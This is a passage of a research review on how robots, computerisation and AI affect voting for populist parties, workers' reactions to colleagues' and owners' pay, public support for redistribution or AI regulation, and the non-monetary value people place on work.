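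Robots may well have moved some votes to Trump without deciding the election. His combined margin in the three states was under 78,000 votes, so almost anything that affected many voters could have decided the result. David Autor and colleagues calculated in *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election* that the three states would have gone to Clinton if imports from China had grown half as fast.

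### What regional comparisons can't separate

The American study used 19 industries and the European one 11. The car industry uses the most robots, so both studies largely compare car-making regions with other places, and anything else that changed politics in those regions could look like an effect of robots. For example, Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, had opposed the American government's 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. Republicans may have done unusually badly in car-making areas in 2012, in which case some of Trump's gains there were a return to normal. But Frey and colleagues got almost the same results after dropping the 5% of counties most exposed to robots, and Anelli and colleagues' individual results also held without car workers.

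Shift-share studies tend to overstate their precision too. In *Shift-Share Designs* (2019), Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales gave American industries randomly generated shocks and tested whether these "affected" local labour markets. The usual methods should have found a significant effect in 5% of trials, but they found one in up to 55%. Two distant towns with the same industries face the same shocks, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Both robot studies allow for similarities among places in the same area, but not among distant places with similar industries.

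Even precise regional estimates wouldn't show who changed their vote. It could be displaced workers, their relatives or shopkeepers who lost customers. As with the Swing riots, comparing places also can't show how much machines contributed to the nationwide change in voting.

The robot studies also provide little evidence about workers whose pay is rising. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced wages and employment in exposed American areas, especially for people without college degrees. Anelli and colleagues note that in Germany, new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated, but low- and medium-skilled workers earned less. Many people in these studies therefore had ordinary economic reasons to be angry.

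### Routine workers who keep their jobs

Some people react to automation without having lost a job. When Anelli and colleagues measured exposure by current occupation, which excluded the unemployed, the link with radical-right voting was about as strong. *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction* found that Norwegian workers were somewhat more afraid of being replaced where employers had introduced more robots.

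Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, studied routine workers, whose jobs follow set procedures that machines can copy. They make up a quarter to a third of the workforce in rich democracies. Relatively few are laid off when technology changes. Most stay until they retire, and their employers don't replace them. Using repeated surveys of the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Kurer compared routine workers who stayed in their jobs with those who left by one of three routes. He weighted the groups to resemble each other in their recorded characteristics.

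Right-wing populists drew support from people who felt they were slipping down the social hierarchy, not from the unemployed or people in acute hardship. Workers who kept routine jobs became more receptive to nostalgic and socially conservative politics, whereas those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands. In an earlier version of Kurer's paper, workers' support for populists faded once they left routine work, whether they ended up better or worse off.

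This is closer to the puzzle of backlash amid rising average pay, because a worker can keep the same job and wage while other people move ahead. But it doesn't show that automation caused the resentment. Routine jobs are also easier to move abroad, and workers who stay in them may differ from those who leave in ways the surveys didn't record. The workers who felt left behind also weren't necessarily getting richer. Moawad and Oesch found that real incomes stopped rising for the working class in Germany and the United States in the 1980s but kept rising for the middle class.

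### Workers who gained from digital technology

Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, found that the beneficiaries of computerisation became more likely to support the parties in power. This is evidence against the idea that workers resent technology even when it raises their pay. The study used British surveys that followed 61,071 people between 1997 and 2017, and measured how much computing equipment, communications equipment and software each worker's industry had per employee. It compared the same person at different times within the same industry, which removes the effect of personality, upbringing and any other characteristic that doesn't change.

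An extra £1,000 of digital capital per worker, a large change for most industries, raised a university graduate's net pay by about 40p an hour, or £768 a year. It lowered the pay of someone with no qualifications by about £312 a year and slightly raised their risk of unemployment. Workers with A-levels (the exams British students take at 18) or higher qualifications, who made up 61% of the sample in 2015, gained on average. People who had only the exams taken at 16 saw little change in pay. About a fifth of workers, all with few or no qualifications, were worse off.

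Among graduates, the same increase in digital capital raised turnout by 0.64 percentage points and support for the Conservatives by about 0.6 points. Workers who gained also became more likely to support the governing party, whether Labour or Conservative. Less educated workers moved away from the Conservatives, with some evidence that the least skilled moved towards the right-wing populist UK Independence Party. The results held when Gallego and colleagues used American digital investment as an instrument.

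Robots and computers may have had different political effects because they affected different people. More than 90% of British industrial robots in 2017 were in manufacturing, whereas every industry bought computers. The sample excludes people who had left the labour force, so it probably misses some of the worst-affected workers.

This study is some of the best evidence against the idea that rising pay fails to satisfy people if owners gain more. It isn't conclusive, because it compares workers in industries that digitalised at different speeds and controls for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, so it would not detect an effect if the falling labour share angered everyone equally. It also didn't measure how much the owners of each industry gained.

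### Falling behind while incomes rise

Brian Burgoon, Sam van Noort, Matthijs Rooduijn and Geoffrey Underhill tested the effect of relative gains more directly in *Positional Deprivation and Support for Radical Right and Radical Left Parties* (2019). They divided each European country's population into ten income groups and measured how much faster, on average, the other groups' incomes had grown than each group's own. If one group gained 10% while the others averaged 25%, its positional deprivation was 15 percentage points, even though its members were better off. They matched these figures to voters in the European Social Survey from 2002 to the mid-2010s.

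People in groups that had fallen behind were more likely to support radical parties, even after allowing for their current income. Falling behind the richest groups was associated with support for the radical left but not the radical right, while gaining more slowly than the poorest groups was associated with support for the radical right but not the radical left.

Many of the groups that fell behind had rising incomes, so this evidence comes closer than any of the robot studies to testing whether people can be dissatisfied even when their wages rise. But the measure tracks groups, so it misses people who lost income while their group gained. It also doesn't separate wages from capital income or identify why incomes diverged, so a group may have fallen behind because of a tax cut or a property boom.

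Burgoon and his co-authors' results imply that a falling labour share should help the radical left, because the richest households own most of the capital. But Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, a summary of the 2021 article, that robots helped the radical left less than the radical right. Resentment of owners is therefore unlikely to be the main reason exposed workers turned to the radical right.

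But voters can only choose among the parties on offer. Dolan quotes Piero Stanig, a co-author of the article, who suspects that the reaction favoured the right partly because unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, had declined. Anelli and colleagues add that mainstream left parties had moved towards the centre and that promises of redistribution became less believable when governments were short of money. If the decline of unions mattered, left-wing parties should have gained more from robot adoption where unions remained strong. Stanig and his co-authors were collecting data on union membership to test this.

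*Who Is Left Behind?* uses a measure of people's relative income and concludes that losing economic status, rather than worsening finances, drives people to the populist radical right. But if people mainly care about their rank, a boom in capital income may not bother them much, because everyone keeps the same rank if the income of the richest tenth doubles and nobody else's changes. A skilled worker loses rank when people who used to earn less overtake him, which has little to do with how income is divided between labour and capital.

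People can also compare their lives with their own past or with what they once expected. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, studied the political effects of the gap between the status Germans expected as children and the status they reached. Gest (2025), in *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies*, reports that in a survey of nearly 20,000 people in 19 European countries, those who felt worse off than in the past were more likely to support populists. Supporting populists may also make people feel worse off, because populist politicians tell their supporters that life used to be better. Either comparison could disappoint a worker even if profits had not risen.

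### Trade, culture, austerity and local decline

Stanig says that automation is only one of many causes of the radical right's rise. Trade is the closest rival explanation, since imports from China also eliminated factory jobs. The two usually hit different industries, so their effects can be separated, and Frey and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they controlled for Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs. Bocconi University quotes Italo Colantone as saying that people who lose from trade and from automation tend to react similarly at the polls. But he thinks a country's options for responding differ, because import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to thrive and could help pay for redistribution.

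Diana Mutz argued for a cultural explanation in *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). She compared interviews with the same Americans in 2012 and 2016 and found that changes in their finances did little to predict who moved to Trump. Worries about the standing of white Americans, and of the United States in the world, predicted these shifts better. Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data in the same year and concluded that status worries and material interests overlapped too much to rule out the economic explanation.

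Gidron and Hall, in *The Politics of Social Status*, doubt that economic and cultural explanations can be fully separated. Less educated men in many rich countries felt that their social standing had fallen between the late 1980s and 2014, and people who felt low in status were more likely to support the radical right. A decline in well-paid factory jobs could have lowered these men's status, and so could a culture that came to value a degree more than hard physical work. Automation might have contributed to the decline in jobs without having much to do with the change in culture.

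Cuts in public spending also affect poorer industrial places most. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) found that support for the UK Independence Party grew more in areas and among people exposed to the British government's welfare cuts after 2010. Fetzer estimated that without these cuts the country might have voted to stay in the European Union. However, Jane Gingrich's work on welfare states suggests that more spending may not prevent a reaction to automation.

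Some people may vote on how their town is doing rather than how they are doing themselves. In *Golfing with Trump* (2021), Andrés Rodríguez-Pose, Neil Lee and Cornelius Lipp found that Trump gained most in American counties with close-knit communities that had been losing people and jobs for decades. A retired teacher on a secure pension could vote for him because the main street was empty. A measure of robot exposure based on her own job would not count her as exposed, even if robots had closed some of the factories whose workers used to shop there.

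*The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (2024), a meta-analysis by Gábor Scheiring and colleagues, covers 36 studies that tried to identify the causal effect of economic insecurity on populism. All 36 found a significant effect, and they commonly attributed about a third of recent populist surges to economic insecurity. That third includes insecurity from every source, including trade and austerity, so automation alone would account for less. Scheiring and colleagues found evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak or no effects were less likely to be published, but the effect remained significant after they corrected for it.

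### Whether the robot results carry over to AI

The data on robots and digital investment end in 2017 or earlier, before chatbots and AI agents were in common use. Support for the radical right has kept growing since then. Far-right parties won more than 20% of the vote in the 2024 European Parliament election, according to Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025).

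The workers who lost out to industrial robots were typically factory workers without degrees, whereas in Britain the best-paid workers are the most exposed to AI. *What is Work For?* points out that measures of exposure based on routine tasks also work badly for AI, because it can do non-routine office work as well. Researchers can count the robots an industry has bought, but AI exposure scores usually measure what AI could do rather than what firms use it for.

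Research on AI and politics has so far focused on attitudes rather than votes. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found weaker support for the left among western Europeans exposed to AI. This resembles the behaviour of the British graduates who gained from computers, not the turn to the radical right among people exposed to robots. If AI eliminates exposed professionals' jobs instead of raising their pay, they will have more in common with the car workers, though they will have more education, more savings and a stronger habit of voting. Kurer's findings suggest that people who remain in shrinking professions deserve as much attention as those who are laid off.

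## Experiments on how workers react to other people's pay

Experiments can isolate how a worker reacts to other people's gains, which election results can't do because his own pay, job security and town often change at the same time. Researchers have paid some workers more than others, or told a random group what their colleagues earn, and recorded who worked less, complained or quit. In most of these studies, workers react badly when colleagues in the same job earn more than they do, and even a raise may not satisfy them. There is much less evidence that they resent the gains of bosses or owners in the same way.

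### A raise that is smaller than a colleague's

The closest test comes from an American retail chain with more than 700 stores. When the federal minimum wage rose in October 1996 and September 1997, the chain also gave raises to many workers who already earned more than the new minimum. It grouped workers into 15-cent bands by their old wage and gave everyone in a band the same new wage. In 1996, for reasons unrelated to their work, someone on $4.39 an hour got a 36-cent raise to $4.75, while someone on $4.40 got a 45-cent raise to $4.85.

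Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2019), in *Fairness and Frictions*, used 6,691 of these raises to study who left. They compared each worker with an average of nine peers in the same job and store with similar starting pay. If all of a worker's peers got an extra 10 cents, about 2% of pay, the chance that she would leave within three months rose by about 9 percentage points from the usual 23%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 15 points. The median worker stayed for about nine months after the raise. An extra 10 cents for her peers shortened that by about a month, and an extra 10 cents for her lengthened it by about the same amount.

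Giving everyone in the group the same raise had no clear effect on how long people stayed. They may still have cared about the money, because the estimates are consistent with a 1% raise for everyone reducing departures at nine months by as much as 11%.

Dube and colleagues found no sign that peers' raises predicted a worker's later pay. This counts against another possible explanation, that workers treated a colleague's raise as news about their own prospects. The reaction came mainly from people whose peers already earned more than they did, which suggests a sense of unfairness.

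Their model makes a worker's satisfaction depend on her own wage, w, and on the gap between it and her peers' wage, p. In its simplest form,

$$U = a\,w + b\,(w-p)$$

A raise then leaves her more satisfied only if

$$\Delta w > \alpha\,\Delta p, \qquad \alpha = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A worker cares only about her own pay if α is 0, and only about the gap if it is 1. The retail estimates imply a value between 0.6 and 1.6, depending on the time since the raise. A value above 1 would mean that an equal raise for everyone makes people less satisfied, so the upper end is probably noise.

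The raises were small, and Dube and colleagues caution against applying the results to much larger raises. About half of the workers were teenagers and almost all worked part-time, so quitting was probably easier for them than it would be for someone supporting a family.

### Learning what colleagues earn

In March 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California state employees online. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) used this database to test how workers react to learning what colleagues earn, without changing anyone's pay. They emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, and surveyed all staff there a few days later. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to nearly half. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the new users looked up people in their own department,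 while about a quarter looked up high-profile employees.

Among the 6,411 people in the main analysis, satisfaction fell by a tenth of a standard deviation for those paid less than the median for their department and type of job. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. People above the median did not become more satisfied. These figures are averages over everyone who received the email, including many who never looked at the site, so the effect on those who did look was probably larger.

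Card and colleagues also checked who was still in the campus directories two to three years later. Turnover was 2.3 percentage points higher among the lowest-paid quarter of those who had received the email, but the difference could be due to chance. Only about a fifth of staff had answered the original survey, although among those who answered, people who had received the email looked similar to people who hadn't.

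A person's pay rank within the department predicted their reaction better than the size of the pay gap did. Along with the voting studies, this gives reason to doubt that a boom in capital income would by itself cause much resentment.

Not all studies find that people mind when others get more money. In laboratory experiments by Gary Charness and Peter Kuhn (2007), workers' effort depended strongly on their own wages but not on their co-workers'. Kuhn and colleagues found in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2011) that Dutch people were no less happy when their neighbours won the lottery. But a lottery win is luck, while workers can blame their employer for paying a colleague more.

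### When workers accept unequal pay

Workers may accept that a colleague earns more if they can see why. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) reports a month-long experiment with Indian manufacturing workers in units of three. In some units, chosen at random, everyone earned the same flat daily wage, while in others, workers who had been more productive at the start earned more. This let the researchers compare people who earned the same amount but had differently paid colleagues.

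Where it was hard to tell how much colleagues produced, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. Workers were paid by the day, so those who stayed away presumably lost money. Where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect on output or attendance. Automation may make this link between pay and output harder to see, because it is hard to tell how much of a colleague's extra output comes from her own work and how much from her software.

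Workers may also welcome high pay above them if they hope to earn it themselves. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, studied 2,060 employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia. Managers there typically earned about two to seven times as much as the employees who were asked about them. Employees guessed the average pay of their managers and of their peers, and a random half then received accurate information about it. The researchers used the bank's records to track employees' hours, emails and sales.

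| Effect of believing that the group earns 10% more | Managers | Peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours in the office | +1.5% | −9.4% |
| Emails sent | +1.3% | −4.3% |
| Sales | +1.1% (could be chance) | −7.3% |

The 9.4% fall in hours is only just statistically significant, and the true effect could be close to zero. The opposite effects of the two comparisons are better supported, since they appear in all three measures.

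Bank employees who learned that their managers earned more expected higher salaries for themselves five years later. The extra effort came from employees who had learned about pay in jobs within a few promotions of their own. Learning about high pay in jobs they couldn't hope to reach had almost no effect. Cullen and Perez-Truglia warn that the results may not apply to people without a career ladder, such as Lyft drivers. Workers usually can't become shareholders through promotion, so an employer's high profits from automation don't give them the same reason to work harder. But the bank employees didn't work less when they learned about salaries that were out of reach, either.

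### Which profits people call unfair

In telephone surveys from the 1980s that dealt directly with profit, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler described imaginary business decisions to people in Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether each was fair (*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, 1986). About 100 to 200 people answered each question below.

| What the business does | Judged unfair |
| --- | --- |
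| A profitable company cuts pay by 5% because other people would work for less | 77% |
| A company that is losing money makes the same cut | 32% |
| A shop cuts an employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour after a local factory closes | 83% |
| The employee leaves and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27% |
| A factory's costs fall by $20 a table and it keeps the whole saving | 47% |
| A factory's costs fall by $40 a table and it cuts the price by $20 | 21% |
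| A grocery chain charges 5% more where it has no competitors | 76% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the answers with a rule they call dual entitlement. Under this rule, workers and customers are entitled to the wage or price they are used to, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may make them worse off to protect that profit but not to increase it. It has no clear duty to share a gain that leaves them no worse off. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people judged savings from greater efficiency much like savings from cheaper materials.

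This rule implies that automation that raises profits without cutting anyone's pay would divide opinion, even if the labour share falls. However, the question about tables concerned prices rather than wages, and workers may feel more entitled to a share of a saving than customers do, especially if they helped to produce it. The rule also implies that people would object much more to profits from market power, one of the rival explanations for the falling labour share, and that they would object if a profitable firm replaced its staff to save money. Only 25% mentioned replacing a gardener's two workers with cheaper ones, or bargaining down their pay, as a fair response when his business was doing well, compared with 67% when business was poor. The replacements were people, so respondents might answer differently about machines.

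The surveys also show that whether people think a pay change is fair depends heavily on what they treat as normal. With no inflation, 62% thought it unfair for a company making a small profit to cut pay by 7%. With inflation at 12%, only 22% objected to a 5% raise, although the loss in buying power was about the same. Workers may therefore tolerate an open pay cut less well than a slow loss hidden by inflation, like the one in average American pay in the second quarter of 2026. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest that people may come to accept terms that seemed unfair at first. If so, anger about a lower labour share could fade even if the share never recovers.

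People will give up some money to punish unfairness. In one experiment, most players would rather lose $2 than accept an unfair division of $10. In another, about three-quarters of students chose to split $10 with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly rather than $12 with one who had not, giving up $1 to do so. A strike can cost weeks of pay, so these experiments show that the motive exists but not that it is strong enough to sustain a strike.

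### Newer evidence on AI

Firms do not seem to plan to share much of their gains from AI. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of German employers, found that firms expecting financial gains from automation added only about 0.3 percentage points to their planned wage increases, which averaged 6.3%. It cites an estimate by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that only 3–7% of the productivity gains from chatbots reached workers as higher wages. Many workers may therefore be in the situation the dual-entitlement rule describes, where pay holds steady while profits rise.

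*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and reduced pay by 40% without harming people's motivation or sense of fairness, apparently because they reacted less emotionally to a machine's judgement. If people blame machines less than human bosses, automation could reduce resentment. But the experiment varied who set the pay, not who profited, and workers who know that an owner profits from the machine may be less forgiving.

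In a more direct test, researchers would tell employees of a real firm how much it had earned by automating, and randomly vary how much of that went to shareholders, executives and other staff. The researchers would keep each employee's own pay fixed and record whether employees signed a petition, joined a union or voted to strike.

### From colleagues to owners

In the first section's example, workers' pay rose by 15 while capital income per worker rose by 35. The raise would leave workers less satisfied at any α above 0.43 (15 divided by 35). The lowest retail estimate was 0.6, so this would happen if workers compared themselves with owners as strongly as the retail staff did with their peers.

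The limited evidence on reactions to the pay of people further up the hierarchy suggests a smaller α. Card and colleagues sent some California staff a different email, about a website that listed only top administrators' salaries, to check that the phrase "pay inequality" in their emails had not itself upset people. This email had no detectable effect on low-paid staff's satisfaction or their plans to look for other work. Only 503 people in the analysis had received it, and some may never have looked at the site, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The bank employees likewise hardly reacted to the pay of managers whose jobs were out of reach. However, administrators and managers earn salaries, and people might resent profits more, particularly if they think the profits came from their own work or their colleagues' lost jobs.

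Workers also can't resent gains they don't know about. The bank employees underestimated their managers' pay by 14% on average, and those who learned the true figure did not tell their colleagues. A fall in the labour share is even harder to notice from inside a workplace, so workers may react only if unions, politicians or the news draw attention to it.

The experiments are more informative about resentment among workers. Automation often raises some people's pay more than others', as it did for British graduates compared with people who had no qualifications. When a firm pays out part of its owners' gains from AI as bonuses, workers can also start comparing their bonuses with their colleagues', as they did over the bonus gap at Samsung.

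These studies measured satisfaction, effort, attendance and quitting, but not votes or strikes. The research on positional deprivation linked relative gains to voting, but not through an experiment. A worker who quits over a colleague's raise acts alone, and leaves one fewer person to join a protest at that workplace. Breza and colleagues found that unequal pay also made co-workers less able to cooperate, even when cooperating would have benefited them all. Unequal raises might therefore make workers angrier but less able to strike together. If every worker got the same raise and only the owners gained more, workers would have less reason to resent one another, and might find it easier to act together even if each was less angry.

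## Surveys and survey experiments on automation, blame and redistribution

Workers can't react to automation they haven't noticed, so researchers have used survey experiments to tell them about it. They give a random group of respondents something to read about automation, such as a news story or a politician's statement, and compare what this group wants from the government with what the other respondents want. People usually accept that machines threaten jobs, but this changes their political demands much less than hearing that jobs have gone abroad. Early experiments on AI suggest that it may be easier to win support for restricting the technology than for redistributing income.

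### Telling people that machines threaten jobs

Many Americans blame immigration and trade for lost jobs. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested whether they would change their minds if they learned that automation was the greater threat. *No Rage Against the Machines*, which first circulated in 2019 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2022, reports three experiments that gave Americans information about automation and jobs. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not reduce their opposition to immigration and trade. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that it also did not increase support for retraining programmes, and Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes Zhang as concluding that greater awareness did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

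Zhang told Axios that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and that his supporters might instead feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers. The experiments are weak evidence for this. Someone can accept that machines threaten jobs and still think that immigrants do too. Opinions about immigration also form over many years, so a short survey text may not shift them, even if losing a job first led to them. Where robots did replace workers, voters may have reacted to their town's decline without connecting it with machines.

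An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and gave a random group scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market. Most respondents saw digital technology as a major threat to overall employment and a cause of rising inequality, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. The information made people less worried. It also shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

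### Machines, foreign workers and bad managers

In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) paid Americans a dollar each to fill in a short online survey. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* analyses 5,685 of the responses. Most participants read an invented news article about a garment factory with 900 workers that was about to close. Depending on the version, a spokesman blamed the closure on new technology, falling demand, mistakes by managers, or global competition that had led the company to move production to France or Cambodia. Every version of the closure story said that many workers would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay. A control group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses.

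Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial help such as unemployment benefits or retraining, or restrict clothing imports. The table shows the share who chose import restrictions, adjusted for differences in age, education and similar characteristics.

| Reason for the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
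| No closure (control group) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| Managers' mistakes | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| New technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand | 15% | 9% | 29% |
| Production moves to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |

The automation story raised support for import restrictions by 5 percentage points and the Cambodia story raised it by 20, although the workers suffered the same harm in both. Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" added 6 points. People evidently cared about who or what had caused the job losses as well as how bad they were.

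Financial help was the most popular choice, with 70% support in the control group. The automation story may have raised support by a few points, but the only clear increase, about 7 points, came when managers were at fault. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people didn't want to reward bad managers with import restrictions, which help employers as well as workers.

The survey doesn't show that people accept automation, because it gave them no way to oppose it, such as taxing it, delaying it or requiring the company to keep its staff. Respondents could also pick only one response, so anyone who switched to import restrictions could no longer choose financial help. The sample was younger and better educated than the American population, and people answered immediately after reading the story. Because the story always ended in unemployment and lower pay, the experiment can't show how people respond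 to automation that raises wages.

Import restrictions can't reverse a closure caused by new technology, yet 14% of those who read the automation story chose them as a remedy. Wu (2022), in *Misattributed blame*, argues that this kind of mistake is common. Workers whose jobs are at risk of automation feel less secure, and in a 2016 survey of American voters they were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration. Wu concludes that their grievances have economic origins, but that they often blame the wrong cause and so demand policies that do little for them.

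This could explain how robots help the radical right without voters mentioning robots. But Wu's data come from a survey rather than an experiment, and the workers need not be confused. Someone who might lose her job to a machine has more to fear from any further competition. She may also think that a government can stop a shipment of clothes more easily than a change in technology.

All of these surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though Arntz and colleagues first published their results just a few months earlier, in July. At that time, "automation" would have made most people think of robots and factory machines.

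### What people want after hearing about AI

Two newer experiments let people support restrictions on the technology. In the first, by Anelli and co-authors (2025), workers watched videos of a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, doing the most common core task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Earlier studies that measured only support for welfare and retraining could have missed such a reaction.

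Battiston and colleagues ran the other experiment themselves, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. One random group read an invented politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and that the government should protect workers. A second group read an optimistic statement promising higher productivity and new jobs, a third read a balanced statement combining the two, and a control group read nothing.

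In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who wanted intervention did not agree on its form. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution, education and regulation slightly and by similar amounts. Simply reading about the subject may have led people to tick more boxes. But the pessimistic and optimistic statements clearly differed in their effect on support for taxing robots.

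The statements did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that their respondents worried more about society than about themselves, as most of Arntz and colleagues' respondents seem to have done. But when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again around the turn of the year, those who had read different statements no longer wanted different policies. In the meantime, Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen, which may have mattered more to them.

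Politicians may have little to gain from raising automation as an issue. Battiston and colleagues cite Borwein and co-authors (2024), who found that promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was automation or AI than when it was immigration or offshoring. Both studies are from 2024 or earlier, and AI has since become far more capable, so voters may now be easier to mobilise.

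### Exposed workers who want less redistribution

If automation makes people want protection, workers in more exposed jobs should demand more of it. But in a study summarised in IFOW's *Technological risk and policy preferences*, workers' objective risk of automation did not predict support for redistribution or for slowing technological change. Workers were generally optimistic about new technology. The study suggests that few politicians had connected automation with the need for redistribution. It adds that routine workers may be less willing to adapt and so may prefer policies that prevent change to policies that compensate for it.

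Exposure to AI may even reduce demand for redistribution. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranjit Lall of Oxford University found that Western Europeans in exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. If they expect AI to raise their earnings, as Lall argues, they have a reason to avoid parties that would tax the gain. Lall also notes that the populist right has become increasingly favourable to welfare spending.

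This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for industrial robots. But AI-exposed jobs tend to be well paid, and well-paid people have usually opposed redistribution for reasons unrelated to AI. Unless a study controls for income, education and type of job, a link between AI exposure and political views does not show that people expect to gain from AI.

In contrast to Lall's result, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports that people more exposed to AI in 26 European countries were more likely to support the radical right. It measures exposure by how closely an occupation's tasks match the capabilities described in AI patents. The countries and the measure may both explain the difference. The data come from rounds 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, conducted between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Few workers could have been reacting to language models then,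 so the result may reflect older kinds of automation or other features of the exposed jobs.

Exposure scores also combine two groups with opposite interests. A lawyer who uses AI to take on more clients and a translator whose clients now use AI instead may have equally exposed jobs. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* therefore adds a measure of complementarity, meaning how far AI helps people in an occupation instead of replacing them. It finds that both exposure and complementarity affect demand for redistribution and support for right-wing populists. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked people in Britain more directly, with separate questions about the risks and opportunities they expected from AI at work.

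### How much people value work apart from pay

This research has treated a job mainly as a source of income. *What is Work For?*, published in November 2026 by Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind, examines what else people would lose if AI took their jobs. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. The Indian sample was recruited online and consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs.

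Jacobs sorted 6,224 of the survey's respondents into four profiles based on which aspects of work they rated most important. "Transactional" workers mainly value pay and benefits. "Intrinsic" workers value purpose, learning or contributing to society, "community" workers value the company of others, and "status-driven" workers value recognition.

The survey then asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income. The first offer was 60% of their current salary, with benefits such as pensions and health care unchanged. If they refused, the offer rose in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 120%. The survey also asked what they would do with their time if they lost their job and received a basic income.

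| Profile | Share of workers | Would refuse 120% of salary | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Intrinsic | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

About three-quarters of workers would quit in exchange for their full salary or less, and a fifth would refuse even 120% of it. The refusal rate was similar for low, middle and high earners, at 21%, 18% and 22%. It was highest in India, at 29%, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

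Jacobs represents the choice with a simple formula. The lowest income for which someone would quit is

$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}$$

where M is the person's salary, N_W is the value of what the job provides besides money, and N_NW is the value of what life outside the job would provide, including free time. Dividing by α, the value of an extra dollar, converts the difference into money. Someone who earns $60,000 and turns down $72,000 therefore values the job at more than $12,000 a year above its pay. But a slight majority would accept 80% of their salary. For a typical worker on $60,000, the job is worth about $12,000 a year less than its pay, because leaving it would bring freedom that he values more than anything else the job offers.

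The answers give some support to both sides of the debate over income guarantees. Most people say they would give up their job for less than they now earn, while a substantial minority say that money would not make up for losing it. Losing a job to AI could feel different from choosing to leave one. Nobody in this survey had to quit or received any money, so evidence on actual income payments comes from the policy trials.

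Young workers asked for the least. They have most of their careers ahead of them, so they should have asked for the most if people refused mainly because they expected their salary to rise, though some people may refuse for that reason. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them also asked for less. They may have expected to lose the job soon anyway, or pessimistic people may both expect to be replaced and settle for less.

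The sizes of the four groups are less certain than the differences between them. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to two or three profiles, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those profiles fewer people had scored that highly. Someone who rated both pay and purpose as very important counted as intrinsic. This inflates the share of people who seem to value work mainly for reasons other than money. However, Jacobs got similar results on quitting with a method that does not sort people into groups.

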